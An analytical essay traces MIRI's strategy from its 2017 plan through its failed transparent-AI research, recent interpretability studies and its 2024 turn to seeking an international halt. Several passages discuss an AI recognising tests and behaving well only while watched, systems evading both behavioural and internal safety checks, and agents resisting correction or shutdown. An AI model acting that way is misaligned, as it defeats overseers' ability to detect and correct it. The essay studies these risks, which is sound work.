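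Yudkowsky had asked for trustworthy people in both legal and practical control, but the OpenAI board turned out to have only the legal kind. The staff could take their knowledge elsewhere, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. But destroying the company might not have kept the technology out of other hands, and a plan to erase an AGI in an emergency would be of little use for the same reason if an investor had a copy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft, an investor, had the rights and the ability to carry on the work.

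The OpenAI case did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous AGI, because the directors did not claim that one was about to be launched and gave the staff very little explanation. A law firm that reviewed the events later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Employees might well support a board that showed them clear evidence of danger, but Yudkowsky expected people with ordinary caution to miss the most important dangers. A board that was right to stop a project might therefore have only its own judgment to offer its staff.

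## Could developers understand their system well enough, and what did MIRI's own research achieve?

MIRI wanted AGI developers to be able to show doubters more than their own judgment. Step 7b of its strategy required a full account of how the system thinks, including every assumption behind its safety. If an assumption failed, a board with this account could show its staff which one.

### Passwords and safety-stories

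For details, MIRI referred readers of its fundraising post to *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), which it had published six days earlier. Yudkowsky wrote it as a conversation between a computer security expert and a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet.

The expert's main example is a file of passwords that a thief might read. An ordinarily careful programmer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and a thief may find a way to make it do so. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to unscramble. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. The system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

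Hiding more keys would help much less. Suppose there are seven keys and a thief has a 10% chance of finding each. If the chances were independent, the thief would find all seven only once in 10 million attempts. But a thief who discovers a way to read the whole disk gets every key at once. If the chance of that is 1%, the total risk is at least 1%, however many keys the programmer hides.

Yudkowsky called the argument for a system's security its "safety-story", and wanted it to consist of plain facts. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it only states what the designer hopes. In his example, a security expert replaces it with two claims. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as one picked at random from about 1.1 quadrillion. The second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If both are true,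 an attacker's chance of guessing a particular password is below 0.1%.

The second claim can be broken down into three smaller ones: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so this allows at most 780 billion guesses. If an attacker has a million connections, the designer knows which part of the argument has failed.

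Yudkowsky wanted AGI developers to describe which settings of a neural network their training method can reach, and to name a property of those settings that rules out any network that would figure out how to kill its programmers. This would replace statements like "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone". He admitted that his own attempt at such a description still described what he wanted to happen.

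His practical advice was easier to follow. He advised developers to make an AGI measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until a programmer has checked it, rather than guess how quickly it might improve while they are asleep. If the stopping mechanism works, it protects them whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

The comparison with software is most useful as a warning about testing. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰ forms. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make a program misbehave, a computer trying a billion random inputs every second would practically never hit one, but an attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. An AGI searching hard for ways to reach a goal could similarly find a flaw that ordinary testing would miss.

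But secure software also fails. The expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue promises only a chance that a system will take "longer than 24 hours to break". Software companies can repair a flaw after an attack, and one reader of the dialogue pointed out that PayPal became very good at fighting fraud even though it hadn't expected the problem. PayPal could afford to lose money while it learned, whereas MIRI thought the first serious failure of an AGI might kill everyone. AGI developers would therefore need a better argument that their system was safe than most software has, even though the system would be much harder to understand.

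### Why the design had to come first

People write an operating system line by line, so somebody knows what each line is for. Developers instead make modern AI by gradient descent. They choose the general structure of a neural network, the training data and a way of scoring the network's answers. A program then adjusts billions of numbers in the network, a little at a time, to improve the score. Nobody decides what any of those numbers does. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

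Soares (2018) predicted in *2018 Update* that an AGI built on principles like these would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made existing systems much more robust. He also thought people could build one without understanding it. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any understanding of it, and developers with enough computing power might do something similar.

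That is why MIRI wanted leading researchers to choose an understandable approach early (step 8). Suppose a project is two years ahead of its rivals. If it uses an opaque design, it reaches AGI first but then needs three years to make it safe, so a rival overtakes it. If it uses a more transparent design, it takes a year longer to reach AGI but needs only six months of further safety work, so it finishes with six months to spare. The project can't easily switch designs at the end because it would have to redo much of the work.

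In his 2017 memo, Yudkowsky wrote that capability often trades off against transparency. A project committed to a transparent design would therefore repeatedly have to refuse improvements that its rivals could accept.

MIRI gave no calculation for its claim that most designs would need several more years. The claim is plausible for an enormous network that nobody understands, but MIRI also had to show that a more understandable route to AGI existed. Its own research was partly an attempt to find one.

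### What agent foundations produced

By 2017, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had divided the agent foundations work into four areas. The first two were how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it acts on, and how it should model a world larger than itself. The other two were how to stop parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own, and how to hand a job to another agent, such as an AI, with good reason to trust it.

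MIRI's best-known result is logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what they know. The definition of pi settles every digit, so this reasoner would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that some far-off digit is a 7. A computer that has not calculated the digit should assign a probability of about 10%.

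MIRI's researchers imagined a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is proved and nothing if it is disproved, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs. The reasoner has to set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

For example, suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for a share in "this digit of pi is a 7", for one distant digit after another. If about one in ten of those digits is a 7, a trader who sells a share on each digit gains 10 cents per share on average, and the profits grow without limit. The price therefore has to move toward 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than chance.

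This matters for alignment because what a program will do is also a mathematical fact. An AI that builds a successor has to judge how the successor will behave without first running it through every situation. But logical induction is far too slow for practical use, and Soares agreed that machine learning researchers had no reason to use it. He valued it because, a few years earlier, nobody could have written down a good theory of how to make such judgments, even for a computer with unlimited speed.

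In April 2017, MIRI published Soares's scores for its largest technical result in each area, from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), and his predictions for that year's public work.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about mathematics and about a world that contains the reasoner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a successor, even a smarter one | 3 | 4 | 1 |
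| Staying safe despite the makers' mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what the system should value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI had therefore made the least progress in the last two areas, which are probably closest to what the builders of a minimal aligned AGI would need. The predictions for 2017 were low partly because researchers shifted some of their time to private work.

### Deconfusion

Outsiders often complained that MIRI was vague about how such abstract results would make a real AI safer. MIRI's answer was "deconfusion", which Soares defined as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without this concept MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane".

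Soares used infinity as an example. A child may reason that if infinity plus 8 is infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides gives 8 = 0. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were about as confused. Later mathematicians worked out clearer concepts, and now an ordinary student can learn them and avoid the mistake.

Soares believed that "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal were still at the 1700 stage. Nobody worried that AlphaGo would take over the world, because it reasoned only about a Go board. Some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But Soares could not say exactly what reasoning about the real world means, or why a hunter-gatherer's muddled ideas about a forest full of spirits count as a model of reality when a chessboard does not. Step 7b depends on this kind of progress, because developers can't check an assumption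 they don't know how to state.

### The private programme of 2017

In 2017, MIRI began a second line of research based on ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. It involved much more programming than agent foundations did. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with something as widely useful but transparent from the start. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that people could read directly, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and ran experiments on specific alignment problems.

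MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost. Soares wrote that its programs would not be able to distinguish pictures of cats from other pictures any time soon. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that checks many kinds of logical consistency before a program runs. They were looking for what an AGI would need to carry out limited tasks safely, and left CEV aside.

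Soares thought this work could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI hired its first two engineers for it in 2017 and looked for more. In November 2018 he wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it would lead to ways to attack every basic alignment problem.

Hardly anyone outside could check this, because MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", keeping new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares used two comparisons to explain why he could not tell in advance which results might hasten AGI. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower limit for each number, to show how large the error might be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a discovery like that would be safe. Probability theory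 also began as a way to think more clearly, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning.

Soares had practical reasons too. Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted they would get much from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which became far more useful to other physicists once James Clerk Maxwell had turned their contents into a few equations.

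Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get criticism from other scientists and persuade donors that the work was worth funding. The loss of criticism was probably the most serious, since MIRI was looking for new foundations and a mistake there could have wasted years.

### "Largely failed"

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the attempt to build alignable AI on foundations other than gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale. That year it produced Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world. It also produced Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose list of possible explanations may not include the true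 one.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, nearly four times its 2017 budget, though some of this paid for agent foundations and for moving staff during the pandemic. Of the people who had worked on the 2017 programme, some left, some tried to rescue it and others moved to new experiments. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it had made less concrete progress than it had expected.

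MIRI stopped partly because progress was slow. It compared the field to people working under a deadline, who are better off abandoning a slow project for one that might finish in time. When a reader asked about this in 2022, Bensinger said that MIRI's research had produced results, but too slowly for Soares and Yudkowsky to think it would decide whether humanity survived. He added that they had not reviewed his description. MIRI later turned from research to policy.

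In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee was harsher about a large research push, calling it "absolutely the right bet" but saying that it produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so the comment may concern the end of the 2017 programme or something later.

Soares did not know whether the programme had failed because his team carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory behind it was wrong. The answer matters to anyone who might try again, since a better team could avoid the first kind of failure but not the third. Because MIRI kept the technical details private, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, how close the team came, or whether a critic would have found a fatal flaw in the first year. MIRI's published papers are a poor guide, since it said that its public work was unrepresentative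 of its research as a whole.

So the failure is only weak evidence that no transparent alternative to gradient descent exists. It is stronger evidence that a small group could not find one in a few years, and the 2017 strategy depended on somebody finding one before AGI arrived.

### How much can researchers explain now?

The leading AI systems of 2026 were built using the approach that MIRI hoped to replace. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these systems' neural networks after training to try to work out what happens inside them. They can't just read off what each neuron (a small computing unit in the network) does, because one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. So they often train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. Its units are called features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.

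Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly completed the sentence with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

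Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight like this for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their readable replacement network did not fully match the original, so they filled the gaps with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also did not explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. The method comes from Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The largest replacement network in that paper matched the original's most likely next word on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary.

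Researchers have no standard way to convert such results into a percentage of a model's computation. Success on a quarter of prompts certainly doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of the computation, and MIRI's standard covers all the computation that could be dangerous.

An explanation can also work well for a model's successes and badly for its mistakes, which matter more for safety. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an old language model, using a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence. Researchers had already identified "circuits", small groups of components that seemed to perform the task. These circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one case, restoring some missing components raised the match on errors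 from 14.2% to 75.1% with almost no loss elsewhere. The usual test had given researchers little reason to look for these components.

Small changes in wording can disrupt an explanation too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a request whose strongest features were about growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

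They then tested five fairly small models by replacing single words with synonyms. In the worst-affected layer of each network they examined, roughly 8 to 17 of the 20 strongest features stayed the same. Some of the instability came from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction after 21% of these synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff retrained one replacement network and cut the largest mismatch they could not rule out by about 90%. But there were still only two or three of its 20 strongest features that they could prove would survive rewording.

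The work closest to step 8 starts with a network that is easier to understand. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose neurons tend to have one clear meaning each. In one example, 11 neurons alone gave the word "eat" 95% of the probability it had in the full model. With those 11 switched off, the word still had 20% of its original probability, so other neurons contributed as well. The example shows that a language model can contain a mechanism small enough for a person to follow. But it covers only one word in one context, and an AGI would have an enormous number of such mechanisms, which would also affect one another.

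AI may be able to do much of the work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents could explain 84 mostly artificial circuits with 163 labelled parts. The agents proposed explanations, tested them by changing the circuit, and often produced useful answers. Khan and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was checking the answers reliably. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated system can repeat the same mistake in every part of a model it examines, so producing more explanations would not necessarily bring developers closer to MIRI's standard.

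### Is partial understanding enough?

Many interpretability researchers no longer aim for a complete explanation of how a model works. They combine behavioural tests with tools that detect or change particular things inside the model, and judge the tools by whether they make it safer. Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic". Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because trials and experience had shown what it did.

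On this view, developers need to know whether a model is planning to deceive them, and a detector for that could be useful even if they didn't understand how the rest of the network works, such as how it finds the capital of Texas. Supporters can add that MIRI's alternative is a kind of system that nobody knows how to build, so developers have to choose between waiting for it and partly understanding the systems they have.

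The comparison with aspirin is limited because a drug doesn't behave differently in a trial. A capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which would make behavioural tests least reliable for the models that developers most need to catch. A detector that examines the model's internals could help, but only if it still works in situations its makers never tried. Barez and colleagues rate the pragmatic approach as only moderately robust to deception and complete understanding as highly robust. They say complete understanding is hard to achieve in large models, and that its results so far come mainly from small, controlled experiments. They still recommend aiming for it if the goal is to guarantee that a model will never behave harmfully.

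How well developers need to understand their system depends on what they want to do with it. They can learn from a coding assistant's failures, but they might have only one attempt at a pivotal act.

Several partial checks together could still make that attempt much safer. If a behavioural test and an internal detector each miss 10% of dangerous systems, and their failures are independent, only 1% will get past both. But if 5% of dangerous systems have learned to evade both, at least 5% will get through, and adding more checks that those systems can also evade won't bring the share below 5%. Yudkowsky's security expert had the same objection to seven hidden keys. Developers who rely on partial understanding would need to know how often their checks fail together, and they can't easily measure that without a way to recognise the systems that evaded every check.

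## Why did MIRI give the plan up?

By the end of 2020, MIRI's attempt to find a kind of AI that its makers could fully understand had failed. Its leaders kept looking for a technical solution for two more years, with less and less hope that anyone would find one in time. They did not begin asking governments for an international halt until 2023.

### 2021: no way out

In the September 2021 chat, which MIRI published that November, a participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the researchers present if he could dictate their work. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know. He said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He hoped for what he called a miracle, meaning that he was wrong about the problem in some way that made it easier, and he wanted people to be ready to take advantage of it.

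In 2017, MIRI started from a good future and worked backwards along the most likely route to it. Four years later, Yudkowsky could not describe a likely route. He still wanted a small version of the careful project, to test a few ideas with people he trusted who would not publish the results. He would have accepted five particular people at Anthropic, working apart from the rest of the company, or a closed group inside DeepMind.

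Participants also raised political solutions. One said that humanity's inability to refrain from building AGI sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but that "Earth was never going to go down that route". Another participant suggested making the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be "if we all die at the end". He also thought the fear might backfire, because officials could use it to argue that their own country had to build AGI first.

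The participant replied that public opposition had surely delayed human genetic engineering by more than three months. Yudkowsky took the same example as a warning, saying that the public had rejected the good uses along with the bad ones and that research had moved to other countries.

MIRI also published a series of conversations between Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo, Christiano and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, which made the disagreements about alignment much easier for outsiders to follow. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Shah said that he assigned probabilities to many possible futures and saw no reason to concentrate on one. Soares answered that people who were hopeful about AGI almost never described even one hopeful future in enough detail to show that it was consistent. He compared them to someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even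 and odd, and supports the claim by pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd.

MIRI's eight steps had been the kind of story Soares was asking for, and such stories are a good way to find contradictions. But someone who can't name one likely route to success may still know of many unlikely ones that together give a reasonable chance.

### 2022: less hope, but the same plan

In a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The post's title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was real. He proposed judging a project by how much it improved humanity's odds of survival rather than by whether it would save the world. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and doubling them counts as one point of dignity. A project could gain a point by raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to about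 67%.

This gives people a reason to keep working when success is very unlikely. But the first improvement adds only one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival and the second adds 17, so dignity points are a poor guide to how much good a project does. Yudkowsky had worked hardest when he thought the chance was nearer 50%, and he wrote that he was now trying a little less hard. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was probably doomed and that people should try to improve its odds, but objected to the slogan as "demotivating and depressing".

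Some readers took the post as MIRI's official position. Bensinger replied that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and that its researchers disagreed about the odds. In a survey he had run about a year earlier, five of them put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He added that Soares had reportedly seen only a 5% chance of sufficient safeguards in 2014, then became more hopeful for a while before losing that hope. MIRI did technical work in 2014 despite the low odds, so pessimism alone can't explain why it later changed course.

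Yudkowsky's 2017 memo, published at the end of May, opens with a warning about people who keep following an obsolete plan. One example is Luigi Cadorna, the Italian general who kept ordering frontal attacks on trenches and machine guns for two and a half years. In the discussion of the memo, Bensinger still defended a limited AGI that could make two matching strawberries as a better target than CEV. The task-directed plan therefore still had support after MIRI had lost hope that its own research would make it work.

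In June, Yudkowsky explained in *AGI Ruin* why he expected the plan to fail. He would have accepted an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought developers were not on course to build even that.

Yudkowsky rejected both kinds of AGI that MIRI had considered in 2017. A Sovereign would have to learn human values, which he thought were too complicated to teach correctly on the first attempt. A limited AGI would have to let people correct it and switch it off, and MIRI had failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow this without trying to get itself switched off. He still considered the limited AGI the less hopeless of the two.

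Yudkowsky expected that people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited attempts, but he thought they had little time and could not learn from a fatal mistake. He added that an agreement among the leading developers would only postpone the disaster unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In June 2022 he gave this as a reason for despair, but by March 2023 he was calling for something close to such a halt.

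### 2023: an appeal to the public

On 29 March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because he thought the letter asked "for too little" to solve the problem. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, backed by force if necessary. "There is no plan," he wrote, and he argued that if AGI research had to meet even the safety standards of an ordinary bridge, somebody would shut down the whole field the next day.

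*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* gave MIRI's audience a political demand for the first time, but Yudkowsky was not predicting success. He wrote that he and his partner would say "a miracle happened" if governments adopted such a policy. In 2021 he had used "miracle" to mean a lucky surprise about alignment.

Many readers focused on Yudkowsky's willingness to use force. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant had to explain that Yudkowsky wanted governments to be prepared to strike a rogue data centre in some circumstances, and was not calling for a particular attack.

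The response was still larger and more reasonable than MIRI had expected. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing. Later that year, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking how likely an AI doomsday was.

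### 2024: policy comes first

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) formally announced the change in its *Mission and Strategy Update*. It now had three aims: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that agreement, and research, which it expected to be a lower priority than the other two. By then, Bourgon had become chief executive and Soares president.

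The *Communications Strategy* followed on 29 May. The communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote it, according to MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In it, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it would say so bluntly.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to ask only for what politicians already found acceptable. She answered that many other organisations were doing that, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but were milder in public. She also feared that the usual bargaining would weaken any law too much to prevent a catastrophe. She wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." In 2021, Yudkowsky had refused to name the pivotal act he had in mind because it lay outside that window.

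MIRI was not well prepared for its new work. It later recounted that its communications team at the start of 2024 consisted of Bensinger and Duleba. Its new group studying the technical side of AI regulation had two members in April and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so it was mainly redirecting its money rather than growing.

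### Four reasons, and the steps they undermined

Each of MIRI's reasons for the change concerns a different part of the 2017 strategy, though the January update doesn't go through the strategy step by step.

**Alignment research was too slow.** MIRI thought that it and everyone else had achieved very little compared with what was necessary, and that most of the field was avoiding the main difficulties. This undermined step 7b, in which developers understand their system well enough to trust it. Without that understanding, nobody could safely use the minimal AGI of steps 5 and 6.

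**AGI seemed closer.** In MIRI's staff poll of autumn 2023, which used a definition of AGI from the forecasting website Metaculus, the median answer put AGI nine years away, in about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but a single answer of 52 raised it a good deal. In 2017, the staff had thought AGI might well come after 2035. The comparison is rough, because the respondents and the definition of AGI may have changed. But a shorter wait left less time for a careful project to build up a lead (step 7a) or for researchers to steer the field toward better designs (step 8).

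**GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of MIRI's staff had expected.** The staff already thought AGI might come soon, so they mainly learned that developers might need few new ideas, or none, to build an AGI that could destroy the world. MIRI had drawn a similar lesson from AlphaGo in 2017. The success of these systems counted against step 8, because MIRI had hoped the field would leave such opaque methods behind. It also made secrecy less useful to a careful project, since rivals could get most of the way to AGI with published methods and more chips.

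**The public and officials were more willing to listen.** MIRI had treated AGI as the most likely source of a way to end the acute risk period. If governments might agree to stop AI development, a new technology was no longer the obvious way to end that period, which undermined steps 4 and 5.

| 2017 step | MIRI's position by 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1–3: end the danger, then take time to choose a good future | Kept |
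| 4: a new technology ends the danger | Overtaken, because an agreement between governments now looked more likely to do it |
| 5–6: a minimal, task-directed AGI helps to develop it | Still attractive if anyone could align such an AGI, but out of reach |
| 7a: a careful project has a long lead | Not enough, because nobody knew how to use the time |
| 7b: the developers understand their system | Out of reach in the time available |
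| 8: researchers steer the field toward understandable designs | Worth some research, but too slow to rely on |

MIRI therefore rejected very little of the 2017 strategy as false. It reversed its judgement about what was most likely to end the danger, and decided that nobody could do most of the rest in the time left. In the discussion of the January update, a MIRI staff member said that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks like building nanotechnology, the priority would again be to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world. An agreement between governments to monitor large computers would then matter less.

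MIRI also became more open to the idea of a global project. In 2017, Yudkowsky warned people not to attempt a single global AGI project. In 2024, MIRI thought it "more possible" that humanity would take on a huge project to end the acute risk period, though it didn't specify that the project would build an AGI.

### Why a treaty moved ahead of a technical solution

MIRI admitted in the update that, until recently, it had put much more hope in a technical answer to the spread of AGI than in an international agreement. It did so despite seeing little technical progress, because the obstacles to passing and enforcing a worldwide ban seemed so obvious.

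MIRI came to put politics ahead of alignment research because it had lost hope in the research and gained some in politics, although it still considered success by either route very unlikely. MIRI published no probabilities, but suppose that in 2022 it had given a technical solution a 2% chance and a treaty 1%, and that a year later the figures were 1% and 3%. The treaty would then be the more likely route to success, and the total chance would have risen from about 3% to about 4%. This would fit MIRI's statement that the situation looked a little less bleak than a year earlier.

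The success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 contributed to both changes by suggesting that AGI was closer and making the danger much easier for ordinary people to imagine. The evidence for political hope was still weaker than the evidence for technical despair. Interest from magazine readers, a question at a press briefing and a serious discussion in the Senate show that people were paying attention, but not that any government was ready to give up a valuable technology. To justify the change, however, MIRI only had to believe that a treaty was more promising than the technical route, not that it was likely.

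The update also partly answers Yudkowsky's 2021 question about what a delay would be for. He and Soares now thought that humans should not attempt to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted people to make themselves smarter first, for example by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. Yudkowsky had earlier used uploaded researchers as an example of what a limited AGI might make possible. Under the new proposal, people would have to develop the technology without an AGI's help, so they would need far more time.

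Some readers doubted that they would get it. One thought useful uploading or genetic enhancement was decades away, while extremely dangerous AI might be only a few years off. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is right, the embryo would take around 20 years to become a researcher, more than twice the median time to AGI in MIRI's poll. Embryo enhancement could therefore help only after a halt had lasted many years.

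### Lisa Thiergart's dissent

The update includes a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a short-term push for regulation, but she thought MIRI was best at research. She wanted it to keep a substantial focus there and hire more people to run experiments.

Thiergart also disagreed with MIRI's leaders about the audience. They wanted to persuade politicians and the public with fairly simple arguments. She thought stronger technical arguments, preferably with experimental evidence, were scarcer and would do more to convince scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from those companies and from a growing consensus among researchers than from major regulation in the next one to three years. She also wanted MIRI to work on safety standards, including how regulators could measure whether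 an AI system was dangerous.

MIRI partly followed this advice when it started a group on the technical side of regulation, initially made up of Thiergart and one colleague. The larger disagreement remained, because better standards help a regulator decide which systems to allow, while MIRI's leaders wanted governments to halt the development of such systems altogether. But even a halt requires rules about what is forbidden and ways to check compliance, so some of the research Thiergart wanted would be useful under either policy.

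### Did MIRI despair too early?

Christiano had made the main technical objection eighteen months before the update, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought Yudkowsky judged the difficulty of alignment largely from his own experience working on it. But society had spent very little effort on alignment, and MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. So MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AGI that accepts correction was weak evidence that nobody could build one.

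Christiano also thought Yudkowsky often dismissed a whole idea after showing that one version of it would fail. To show that a line of research is hopeless, a critic has to consider all the versions future researchers might invent. Christiano didn't think alignment was easy. He thought people mostly didn't know how hard it was, and that they might fail even if it was easy.

A commenter on the January update compared alignment research to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they all shared the same mistaken ideas about space and time. Einstein then made rapid progress by dropping those ideas. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that a solution within ten years was still possible. The comparison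 is a good reason to have more people try unusual ideas, but a weak reason to expect one of them to succeed by a deadline. Einstein succeeded after many others had failed, and no disaster was waiting if he took another 20 years.

Another critic thought MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Someone else demoralised by the news replied that an organisation should do what it thinks will work, and should not keep up a hopeless effort to trick others into trying. MIRI had not told everyone to stop, and it continued to fund some alignment research of its own. But when a well-known group announces that it no longer expects success, fewer people may start, which could make the prediction partly self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky had acknowledged a similar danger in 2021, when he wrote at Critch's request that people who believe cooperation between AI developers is impossible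 won't attempt it.

Wei Dai supported a pause because he thought the future was likely to lose most of its value. He put the chance of this happening through misaligned AI at about 50%, and the chance of it happening even if alignment succeeded at another 50%, which makes about 75% overall. But he thought MIRI was too confident that alignment was extremely hard, and he worried that this could damage its credibility. If researchers made progress in the next few years, or merely seemed to, the public might stop listening to MIRI about other dangers from AI, and perhaps to everyone else who wanted a pause.

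A MIRI staff member answered that people *should* trust MIRI less if alignment turned out to be easy. They also pointed out that politicians can check that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many fear it won't be solved in time. Politicians can't easily check whether a solution is generations away, so MIRI didn't have to base its public case on that claim. This is a sound argument for caution, but it works less well for a ban with no end date, because a politician who believed that researchers might solve alignment in five years would have good reason to prefer a shorter ban.

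### Or change course too late?

Other critics thought the change was overdue. One reader of MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum had been hoping for it "for a while". In June 2022, Christiano had already judged that ordinary political influence had a much better chance of winning restrictions on powerful computers than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. If Christiano was right, the political route was better even by Yudkowsky's own estimate of humanity's chances, and MIRI took at least another nine months to act on that.

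MIRI says the public mood shifted only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That is plausible, since few people outside the field had used an impressive AI system before then. But MIRI learned how receptive the public was by speaking to it, which it had made little effort to do earlier. In 2021 Yudkowsky turned down the idea of a public campaign without testing it. An earlier start would at least have given MIRI more than two communications staff when the opportunity came. Another reader asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could influence policy at all. The first reader noted that MIRI had hired many of its staff for technical skills that were of limited use in the new work.

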